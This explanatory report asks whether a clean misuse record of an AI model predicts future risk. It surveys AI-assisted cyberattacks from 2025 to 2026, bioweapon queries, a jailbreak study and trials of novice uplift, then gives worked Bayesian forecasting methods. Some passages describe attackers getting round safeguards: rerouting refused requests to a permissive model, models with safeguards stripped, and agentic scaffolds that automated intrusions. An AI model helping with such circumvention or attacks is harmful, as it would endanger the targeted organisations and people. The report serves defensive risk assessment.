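A skilled attacker with a strong motive may still ignore AI if the old methods work well enough. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, list four things that make attackers adopt AI: lower costs, the ability to attack many victims at once, less need for expertise, and at least as good a chance of getting past defences.

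Phishing, or tricking people with fraudulent messages, seemed to offer all four once ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Yet the FBI's complaint centre found no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a provider of free web addresses.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that scammers were probably not limited by the work of writing messages. They also cite an argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Slow adoption could also explain the figures. In any case, experiments had already shown that models could write convincing phishing messages, so the lack of a surge was poor evidence that they couldn't.

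More serious criminals had similar reasons to hold back. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics had kept them from using AI. Researchers told Axios in July that these barriers were starting to fall. Underground markets were selling hacking services and models stripped of their safeguards, and hackers were getting used to fitting AI into their existing work. If many criminals are waiting for the same drop in cost or difficulty, they may all start using AI at about the same time, and a long quiet period would give little warning.

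### AI-assisted cyberattacks, August 2025 to December 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic's regular misuse report described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and had Claude do 80–90% of the work of breaking in. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) notes that the group succeeded against only a small number of them.

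*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later study of misuse, gave the group the highest possible risk score. Dozens of medium-risk attackers used a comparable range of hacking techniques, but this group stood out because it had built a scaffold that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and decide for itself what to do next.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes the Chinese group's way of working among every class of attacker the company investigated. A political activist with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic thinks that a year earlier, each campaign would have needed a team of skilled people. By the time of these campaigns, anyone could download a scaffold that did much of what the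 Chinese group's had done. In 2025, it had been reasonable to think that few others could work this way. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that in the near term, only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt existing models.

Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they show what attackers could do rather than what most of them did. Guru and colleagues used a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Low- and mid-skilled attackers had at first mostly used Claude for preparation, but more of them later used it inside networks they had already broken into.

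An attacker's technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of its variation. This makes it harder to judge an incident-free record by whether any experts have tried, because a person whom investigators would once have dismissed as an amateur may now make an attempt that resembles an expert's.

The rise from 33% to 56% calls for caution. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample was not random. They also accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. The scores measure how concerning a case is, not how likely the attack was to succeed. Anthropic also sees only its own users, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other companies'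 models to avoid being watched.

Anyone who relied on British government figures up to August 2026 would have expected a fairly quiet autumn. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* reports that the NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, and that 204 of them were nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. In the year to August 2026, 337 incidents needed the agency's support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The agency may have counted differently in the two years, so the apparent fall may not be real. Verizon's annual survey of data breaches, which Mishcon de Reya cites, did show attackers changing their approach, as the share of breaches that began with an exploited software flaw rose from 20% to 31%.

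In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, the first month after those figures end. The attackers combined automated tools made for testing an organisation's own security with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. They exploited familiar kinds of weakness. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* lists easily guessed passwords and other problems that organisations had neglected for years. But attackers could now find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

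On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about Artex, a free AI security-testing tool that attackers had adopted. In some cases, they had gone from choosing a target to controlling a privileged account in under three hours. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026). Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı* adds that attackers had used the tool since at least August. One attack, on a South Korean financial company, reportedly exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. In another, in October, attackers went through a supplier and tried to log in to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts.

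On 5 December, the FBI warned more broadly about campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement in which people had played only a limited part. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* relays a New York Times report that officials increasingly suspected hackers affiliated with China of using Artex, a tool any amateur could download, to break into US government systems, including an unclassified one used by the CIA. American agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China rejects the accusation.

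### What caused the rise

Suppose a developer had a model with a clean record up to August 2026. Whether that record was still useful evidence in December depends partly on why attacks increased. If newer models caused the increase, the old model's record may still hold. If free tools caused it, the record is weaker evidence, because attackers can connect the same tools to the old model. If more people got access, the observer can scale up the old risk to match. If investigators only got better at spotting AI use, the record before August was already less clean than it looked.

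Better detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise. UA.News reports that the rise coincided with the appearance this year of free tools such as Artex and Cairn, so attacks with those tools are new and not just newly noticed. British and American agencies also described a rise in the same few months, using reports from different victims. However, publicity may have led more organisations to look for break-ins and report them, which could explain some of the increase.

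The evidence on whether newer models caused the rise is mixed. Their most striking new ability is finding unknown software flaws, but the attackers whom the NCSC described used old weaknesses, so that ability can't explain the rise. But newer models are also better at keeping track of a long task, which may have made the free tools reliable enough for people with little skill.

The effects of free tools and wider access are even harder to separate, because the two arrived together. The first known attacks with Artex date from August at the latest, and the British rise began in September. GLM-5.2, then the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities, had come out in June. An experimenter could separate these causes by running the same tool on the same old weaknesses with a model from 2025 and one from 2026, but in real attacks, investigators often can't tell which model the attacker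 used.

The war with Iran probably added to the American figures, but it began six months before the British rise. The most likely explanation is that usable tools and cheap, capable models became available within a few months of each other, and each made the other more useful. We can be much more confident that attackers' effective effort increased than about how much each cause contributed. That is enough reason for a developer with an old incident-free record to test the old model with the new tools.

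### How soon anyone can get the same ability

A developer can to some extent keep a closed model away from known criminals, but an open-weight model with similar abilities is usually released later. In July 2026, AISI found that the best recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

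How far the open-weight models lagged behind closed ones depended on the task. On short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model, did worse on the network than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the best at hacking even when new. AISI did little to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

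The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, roughly half as much as with either Claude model. A criminal with $1,000 could afford about 20 long runs with GLM-5.2 or, at AISI's price, more than 800 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Extra runs are of little use, though, if the model always gets stuck at the same point.

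It isn't clear that the gap is still closing. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Studies listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the average gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so comparing their figures doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

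Open-weight models can do serious work even though they are half a year behind the leading models. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal gang could easily afford that, though it is a lot of money for a bored amateur.

All these figures compare successive models. The gap between a closed model and the open-weight model that catches up with it shows how long the closed model's record remains a useful guide to the harm itself. If attackers failed with the closed model because its developer kept filtering their requests and closing their accounts, they can try a similar open-weight model four to seven months later, with nobody monitoring it. A closed model from February does not itself become more dangerous because an open-weight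 model catches up with it in June.

Some attackers already switch between models. Anthropic found a platform used by researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform's operator automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has observed Russian hackers retraining open models for their own purposes. A well-guarded model can therefore remain free of incidents because the attackers most likely to cause them are using other models.

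### Who asks about biological weapons

Hacking attracts many people because it pays and they can learn it at home. Biological weapons offer almost no profit, require laboratory work and appeal to very few people. A serious attempt requires someone with the motive, the skill and the materials.

OpenAI and others knew of hundreds of users who had asked a chatbot about bioweapons or poisons, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Pearl (2026) in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. The company suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and the law did not require it to, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. If the newspaper had not found out, these requests would probably not appear in any public record.

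Nobody knows how many of these people would have gone further. Some were probably curious, and others may have wanted to see whether the chatbot would refuse. In the clearest public case of apparent intent, police in India investigated a doctor and others over an alleged plot to make ricin, a deadly toxin. The suspects had allegedly sought information from chatbots and AI search tools. Digi24, drawing on the Guardian, reports in *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

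### When a broken safeguard yields nothing useful

Some of the ChatGPT users received step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. This is alarming if the instructions work, but detailed instructions can be useless, and the usual way of measuring failed safeguards often doesn't distinguish those that work from those that don't.

In January 2026, Riegler and colleagues used a group of small AI models to try to get harmful answers out of two larger ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The requests were for a phishing message, help breaking into a computer, and instructions for making explosives. The small models made 225 attempts on each larger model. Another AI model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. One of the researchers then read every answer judged a success to check whether it contained specific steps that somebody could use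 to cause harm.

| Model under attack | Successes according to the AI judge | Usable harmful answers found by a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 0% |

The judge often misclassified Claude's carefully structured refusals as compliance. Other answers turned the request into something harmless or gave general educational material. With GPT-4o, the judge overstated the harm by about a third, so no single correction would have worked for both models.

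The zero for Claude depends on one person's reading, and the researchers kept no record of the individual decisions. When they regraded the answers with a published scoring method that gives credit for partial help, two automated graders rated 5% and 12% of Claude's answers harmful, compared with 43–44% of GPT-4o's. Nobody hand-checked the answers that the first judge scored as failures, so the count could miss some harmful ones. Both models were out of date by mid-2026. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the large difference between apparent and usable harm for Claude is not in much doubt.

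This kind of overstatement can make a clean record look much better than it is. Suppose an observer believes that 40% of attempts give the attacker usable help and that such help always leads to a noticed incident. Ten attempts without an incident then have a likelihood ratio of 0.006, which would almost prove that the model is safe. But if the attackers got only well-written refusals, those ten attempts did not test what the model could help them do.

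### Trials of novices working with AI

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from controlled trials. By early 2025, AI had done very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) then tested whether AI could help novices do biology tasks at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and their success rate rose from roughly 5% to 17%.

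The effect was much smaller in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks that together modelled how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants got safety training but no instruction in the tasks.

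Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, a difference well within chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is compatible with no benefit or a moderate one, but probably not with the fourfold improvement that novices had shown at a computer.

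Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that many had started one task with a plan that couldn't work. Many people had taken the result to mean that laboratory work depends on practical know-how that a chatbot can't supply. The task began with some choices that required no laboratory skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 77 people with AI had used a combination that could work, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task. Before the notebooks were checked, 56 people had appeared to choose correctly, which put the success rate at 21% and made practical skill look like the obstacle.

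The models had often given wrong advice about those choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so they expect a new trial could show a larger benefit. Their 41% could be too optimistic, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience is a weak defence.

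These findings are fairly reassuring about a mid-2025 model that is still in use, because its wrong advice stays wrong unless somebody prompts it better, adds tools or retrains it. The findings are much less reassuring about its successors, because a trial takes so long to run and publish that the models have usually changed by the time the results appear. This trial ended in August 2025, and the paper is from February 2026.

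### Why the biological record is so weak

The trial also helps show how little we can learn from the absence of an AI-assisted biological attack. Suppose that 20 people a year make a serious attempt and that each has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a noticed attack without AI. If a dangerous model multiplied that chance by 1.4, a year without a noticed attack would have a likelihood ratio of 0.96 and would lower an observer's estimate that the model is dangerous from 20% to 19.4%. Shifting the odds tenfold would take more than 1,100 attempts without a noticed attack.

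Even if the model made the attackers five times as effective, a year without incidents would lower the estimate only to about 14%. These figures are invented, and 20 serious attempts a year may well be far too many. So the clean record in biology mostly reflects how few people have tried, and it would look much the same whether the models helped them a little or a lot.

The small number of attackers still keeps the risk down. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because they thought skill was only one of the things preventing one. But the number of attempts could rise if AI made people who had never considered an attack think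 they could carry one out.

The more immediate concern may be people who already have laboratories. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London quoted by Digi24, says AI amplifies the expertise these people already have. It could help them find genetic changes that make a disease more dangerous. They don't need a chatbot to teach them laboratory technique, so trials of novices show little about how much AI would help them.

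Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served military purposes. Anthropic published five biological cases, all involving working scientists, and does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. Researchers may not know what their work is for. Thousands of scientists worked in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Attempts are therefore hard to count, because the same request can come from someone developing a vaccine or someone contributing to a weapon.

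One of the five cases involved research on bird flu, and Anthropic's filters had limited the scientist to two of its weakest models. The company judged that these helped mainly with clerical work, data analysis and study design, and much less than a stronger model could have. The scientist had skill, a laboratory and the patience to work for weeks, and failures by such a user would be informative. But because the filters blocked the stronger models, the exchanges don't show what those models would have contributed.

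## Projecting risk as attackers' effort grows: a worked calculation

A clean record covers only the effort attackers have already made, so a forecast for the next year also needs a guess about how much more they will make. The following example shows how to combine the two, using invented inputs.

In the first year after an AI model's release, attackers make a hundred attempts to cause a serious incident with it. Each attempt costs $10,000, counting computation, tools and the attackers' time, and all of them fail. The year's total of $1 million is one unit of effort. A forecaster considers two possibilities for the second year:

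- **Effort stays the same.** Attackers make another hundred attempts at $10,000 each.
- **Effort grows.** The total quadruples to $4 million, and the strongest attempt costs $100,000.

The dollar figures measure effective effort, meaning what an attempt would cost at first-year prices with first-year tools. If a free scaffold later makes each dollar ten times as effective, a $10,000 attempt counts as $100,000.

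The forecaster doesn't know whether attackers' efforts add up, as in the cumulative model, or whether only the strongest attempt matters, as in the threshold model. The forecaster therefore makes a forecast under each model and combines the two.

### If efforts add up

In the cumulative model, the AI model has a constant but unknown hazard λ per unit of effort. Before release, the forecaster describes their uncertainty about λ with a Gamma(1, 9) distribution. Its density is 9e^(−9λ), so small hazards are the most likely and the average hazard is 1/9. This prior implies a 10% chance of an incident in the first year.

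The forecast takes three steps:

1. If the hazard is λ, the chance of getting through one unit of effort without an incident is e^(−λ).
2. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by this chance. The result is proportional to e^(−10λ), so the new distribution is Gamma(1, 10), with density 10e^(−10λ).
3. The chance of getting through x more units is e^(−λx). Its average over the new distribution is 10/(10 + x), so the chance of an incident is x/(10 + x).

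With one more unit of effort, the chance of an incident is 1/11, or 9.1%. With four units it is 4/14, or 28.6%. The risk only about triples when effort quadruples because, if the first unit passes without an incident, λ is probably low, and the forecast risk from the other three falls.

Better defences lower the risk as a cut in attackers' effort would. If they halve the hazard, four units of effort carry the same risk as two did before, and the chance falls to 2/12, or 16.7%.

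The formula comes from software reliability. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. With a Gamma(a, b) prior, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a. The example here replaces time with effort and sets a = 1, b = 9 and t₀ = 1. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the paper gives t₀/(t₀ + t), which is the same formula with a = 1 and b = 0. The forecaster's prior therefore has the same effect as adding nine units of incident-free effort to the one unit that attackers actually made.

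### If only the strongest attempt matters

In the threshold model, an incident requires a single attempt that costs more than an unknown amount T. The forecaster doesn't know even roughly how large T is, so they treat it as evenly distributed on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $100 million. That range has six tenfold steps, and T is equally likely to fall in each.

The failed $10,000 attempts rule out the two lowest steps. The other four, which run from $10,000 to $100 million, now have a probability of 25% each. An attempt costing $100,000 crosses one of them, so it has a 25% chance of causing an incident. An attempt costing $10 million crosses three, so it has a 75% chance.

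Further $10,000 attempts have no chance of success, no matter how many there are, unless better tools or lower prices let $10,000 buy more. If it buys twice as much as in the first year, the chance of an incident is log₁₀(2)/4, or 7.5%. If it buys five times as much, the chance is 17.5%. Better defences again have the opposite effect. If they double the cost of a successful attack, a $100,000 attempt counts as a $50,000 one, and its chance of success falls from 25% to 17.5%.

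### Combining the two forecasts

Suppose that before release the forecaster thought the two models equally likely. The cumulative model gave a clean first year a probability of 90%. The threshold model gave it 67%, because four of its six steps lay above $10,000. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the matching probability:

- Cumulative: 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45
- Threshold: 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33

Dividing by their sum gives new weights of about 57% and 43%. The shift is weak evidence about how attacks really work, because the forecaster happened to choose a threshold prior that made an early incident more likely. A more pessimistic prior for λ would have shifted the weights in the other direction.

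If effort stays the same, the combined forecast is 57% of 9.1% plus 43% of zero, or about 5%. If effort grows, the forecast for the same AI model with the same first-year record is 57% of 28.6% plus 43% of 25%, or about 27%.

### What changes with other priors

The table shows the combined forecast when the forecaster changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Effort stays the same | Effort grows |
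|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 27% |
| Prior weight of 80% on the cumulative model | 8% | 28% |
| Prior weight of 80% on the threshold model | 2% | 26% |
| Cumulative prior implies a 50% chance of an incident in the first year | 14% | 43% |
| Cumulative prior implies a 1% chance of an incident in the first year | 0.6% | 12% |
| Threshold could be as high as $10 billion | 5% | 23% |
| 40% chance that no amount of effort would work | 3% | 15% |

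The forecasts with growing effort range from 12% to 43%, so the 27% figure deserves little weight. The increase is more robust, since growth in effort at least triples the risk in every row. The relative increase is largest when the forecaster started out confident that the hazard was low.

The choice between the two models matters a good deal if effort stays the same, because the threshold model then predicts no risk. If effort grows, the threshold model gives 25% and the cumulative model gives 28.6%, but these estimates are close partly by coincidence. If the total quadrupled without any attempt costing more than $10,000, the cumulative model would still give 28.6%, while the threshold model would give zero.

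Changing the bottom of the threshold range doesn't affect the threshold forecast, because the clean year has already ruled out thresholds that low. Raising the top a hundredfold does lower the combined forecast, but only from 27% to 23%.

### When effort grows during the year

Attackers' effort probably changes throughout the year instead of jumping on 1 January and then staying level. A *non-homogeneous Poisson process* describes events whose rate changes over time. If attackers spend effort at a rate e(t) and each unit of effort has a hazard λ(t), incidents arrive at a rate λ(t)e(t). The chance of no incidents during a period is exp(−∫λ(t)e(t)dt). Forecasters can account for new tools and better defences in either λ(t) or e(t), as long as they don't count the same effect twice.

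Suppose the hazard stays constant and effort rises steadily, from a rate of one unit a year in January to seven in December. The total is again four units, so the cumulative forecast for the year is still 28.6%. But only 1.25 units of that effort fall in the first half, and 2.75 fall in the second. In January, the risk for the next six months is 1.25/11.25, or 11%. If those months pass without an incident, the risk for the following six rises to 2.75/14, or 20%, despite the longer clean record.

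The forecaster also has to guess e(t). If attackers are equally likely to spend one unit or seven, the average effort is still four units, but the chance of an incident is 25% instead of 28.6%. Statisticians call a process whose rate is itself random *doubly stochastic*.

### Assuming the worst prior that fits

Forecasters may not be able to defend a complete distribution such as Gamma(1, 9). In *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only the few beliefs they can support, then use whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the worst forecast.

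Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply this to software that may have no dangerous faults at all. The assessor states only the probability P that failure is impossible. They prove that in the worst case, all the remaining probability is on a single intermediate failure rate. A much higher rate would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and a much lower one would add little future risk.

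In the AI example, let s be the chance that a model with this worst hazard gets through the first year cleanly. If the second year brings k times as much effort, the chance that it is clean too is

(P + (1 − P)s^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)s)

The forecaster picks the s that makes this as small as possible. If P is 50% and effort stays the same, the worst s is 0.41 and the chance of an incident is at most 17%. This matches Strigini and Povyakalo's example of a safety system in a fleet of cars, which after one clean year has a more than 80% chance of another. If effort quadruples, the limit rises to 33%. If P is 90%, the limit is 3% when effort stays the same and 6% when it quadruples.

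In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how long a clean record can support a given level of confidence, a period they call the *confidence horizon*. Suppose a company wants to be 95% sure that its self-driving vehicles will have no accident caused by their design. If it was 92% sure from the start that the design could not cause one, clean operation supports 95% confidence for five times as much driving as the vehicles have already done.

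With a fixed number of vehicles, one clean year is therefore enough for the next five. If the company has been adding vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet covers that distance sooner, and one clean year is enough for only about a year and a half. A sudden rise in production shortens the horizon further. In one of their examples, opening a second, identical factory after five years cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 5.8.

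If attackers' effort grows by steady additions, the horizon still lengthens as the clean record does. If effort grows exponentially, as it may when prices fall by a constant percentage and tools spread, the horizon stops lengthening. When total effort to date doubles every year, attackers take about 2.6 years to put in another five times the effort they have already made, whether the record is two years long or twenty. When the total quadruples every year, they take 1.3 years. A vehicle manufacturer can slow production to keep the risk acceptable, but an AI developer has much less control over how hard other people try to misuse its model.

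*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the same gradual approach for aircraft. It notes that flight tests before certification might cover about a thousand flights, while one type of aircraft may make a hundred million or more over its lifetime. The tests can't support a forecast for the whole lifetime, but they may support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six.

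### How conservative the worst case is

The method can provide less protection than the word "conservative" suggests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, set of observations and statistical model. The prior that gives the worst forecast for one year may not give the worst for ten. They also report earlier work in which small departures from independence between successive uses of a program significantly affected the results.

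For AI misuse, the threshold model differs greatly from the assumption behind the 33% limit, which is that every unit of effort carries the same hazard. The limit does not cover a single attempt a thousand times larger than any before it, which has a 75% chance of success under the threshold model in the example.

The method also assumes that past and future conditions are alike. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts a clean operating history only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers this too strict when there is good evidence that the new conditions are no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle with a clean winter record and an assessor who is 90% confident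 that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter trips or similar trials then count for about 120 summer ones.

This argument doesn't apply directly to attackers with better tools and more money, because they are a change for the worse. A forecaster first has to convert the new attackers' work into units of the old effort, as the example does when it counts a $10,000 attempt as $100,000. Any error in that conversion carries over into the result.

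### Where real inputs could come from

Some of the inputs can be roughly measured. The developer of a closed model can count the accounts it has banned for misuse, the tokens they used and the length of their longest attempts. This gives a partial figure for total effort and for the strongest attempt so far. Testers can estimate how much a new scaffold adds by running the old and new scaffolds on the same tasks, then finding how much more they would have to spend with the old one to match the new one.

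Tests at increasing budgets can narrow the range for T. GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest simulated network at a median cost of $168, which largely settled the threshold for that model and network, but not how much more attacking a real network with active defenders would cost. Testers can also find out whether effort adds up by spending the same sum on many short attempts and on a few long ones. If the short attempts never succeed and the long ones often do, the threshold model deserves more weight for that kind of attack.

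The hazard is harder to estimate because it depends on people as well as machines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, to estimate the yearly losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The network combines smaller estimates, including the number of attackers, their chance of success at each stage of an attack and the damage from each success. Some of these depend on benchmark scores, so the forecast changes when a more capable AI model comes out. The smaller estimates are easier to debate and check, but many are still guesses.

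Nobody can currently measure several of the other inputs:

- the effort that people put into misusing an open-weight model on their own machines
- how many attempts succeed without anyone noticing or connecting them with the AI model
- how far attackers who never meet are trying the same ideas
- whether a well-funded group that has shown no interest so far will make an attempt next year

The last of these probably matters most for biological weapons, where a single group could account for most of a year's effort. A forecaster can only try several values and report how much the answer changes. For hacking, the record now includes incidents, so a forecaster should start from the number of incidents and how fast it is rising. The formulas above still apply to particular kinds of attack that haven't happened yet.

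### Does the forecast only reflect the prior?

A sceptic can fairly object that the 9.1% depends mostly on the nine clean units the forecaster assumed, rather than the one they observed. The inventors of these methods say much the same about their own results. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who can test a program for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds that it will run for a million without failing, must already believe the odds are that good before the test.

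Leaving the prior out doesn't help the sceptic, though. Under Littlewood and Strigini's version of complete ignorance, one unit of effort without an incident implies a 50% chance of an incident in the next unit and an 80% chance over the next four. Anyone who finds these figures absurdly high has prior reasons to think the AI model is safer, and can state those reasons for others to examine.

The prior also matters less as clean effort accumulates. Used separately in the cumulative model, the table's pessimistic, original and optimistic priors for λ give forecasts of 67%, 29% and 4% for the next four units of effort after one clean unit. After a hundred clean units, the forecasts are 3.8%, 3.5% and 2.0%. Forecasters who started with these different priors would then nearly agree, provided they all accept the cumulative model.

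A few uses without a failure can greatly lower a worst-case estimate of risk. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an expert who is 99% confident that a safety system fails less than once in 2,000 uses. Because the other 1% could include a system that always fails, the expert must at first allow for about one failure in 95 uses. After only 50 uses without a failure, the worst case is about one in 1,750. But no number of clean uses brings it below one in 2,000, because the expert never said how likely a better system was. A prior can therefore stop a forecast from falling, and forecasters should check that theirs gives some probability to an AI model being truly safe.

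The prior matters least when comparing the two futures. With the Gamma priors used here (a = 1), quadrupling total effort multiplies the cumulative risk by 1.6 to 4, whatever the value of b. So people who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 10% can still agree that it is rising and roughly how fast.

### Can growing effort justify any level of alarm?

The opposite worry is that a forecaster who wants to raise the alarm can always get a high estimate by assuming stronger attackers. With 90 units of future effort, x/(10 + x) is 90%, and under the threshold model in the example, disaster is certain once somebody spends $100 million. The calculation is worthless if forecasters may choose the effort after deciding on the answer.

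Forecasters should therefore state the growth they expect in advance, with a date and reasons, and later compare it with what attackers did. Growth also has practical limits, because a $100,000 attempt needs someone with the skill, the money and a reason to spend it on this harm instead of another. Forecasters who predict such attempts should be able to say who might make them.

The 27% forecast would fall to 5% if attackers' effort turned out not to be growing, and to 17% if new defences halved the hazard and doubled the effort needed for a successful attack.

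A serious failed test would help too. Suppose skilled testers spend $1 million on a single attempt to make the AI model cause the harm in a realistic simulation, and fail. In the threshold model, a $100,000 attempt then has no chance of success. In the cumulative model, the test adds one clean unit. The combined forecast falls from 27% to 19%, and after ten such failures it would be 10%. The first failed test slightly raises the forecast with unchanged effort, from 5.2% to 5.9%. The failure was less likely under the threshold model, so some weight moves to the cumulative model, in which small attempts remain dangerous.

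The test has to be at least as demanding as the attacks it represents. Salako and colleagues discuss *stress testing*, in which testers deliberately give a system more of the situations likely to make it fail. A clean result supports the claim that the system will do at least as well in ordinary use, unless the testers were wrong about which situations are hard. Testers of an AI model could remove its safeguards and use better tools than attackers have. The ten failures would also be weaker evidence if all the testers used the same methods.

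A second year without an incident would also be evidence, but its effect on the forecast depends on what attackers do next. If effort grows as forecast in the second year, there is still no incident, and attackers then hold their effort at the new level, the forecast for the third year is 12.5%, less than half the second year's. If their effort instead grows as much again, to $16 million in total and $1 million for the strongest attempt, the third-year forecast is about 45%, even after two years without an incident.

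## Re-testing, repairing and withdrawing a model as elicitation improves

A forecast of misuse goes out of date when attackers get better tools or bigger budgets, so somebody has to keep updating it. If the predicted risk becomes too high, the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards or withdraw the model, and the owners of likely targets can make them harder to attack. How much of this is possible depends largely on whether the developer still controls the model.

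### Testing one period at a time

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a test in which a red team stands in for the people who might misuse a model. In its example, the team is a hundred full-time contractors. They outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and are probably each more skilled, so their failure would be reassuring.

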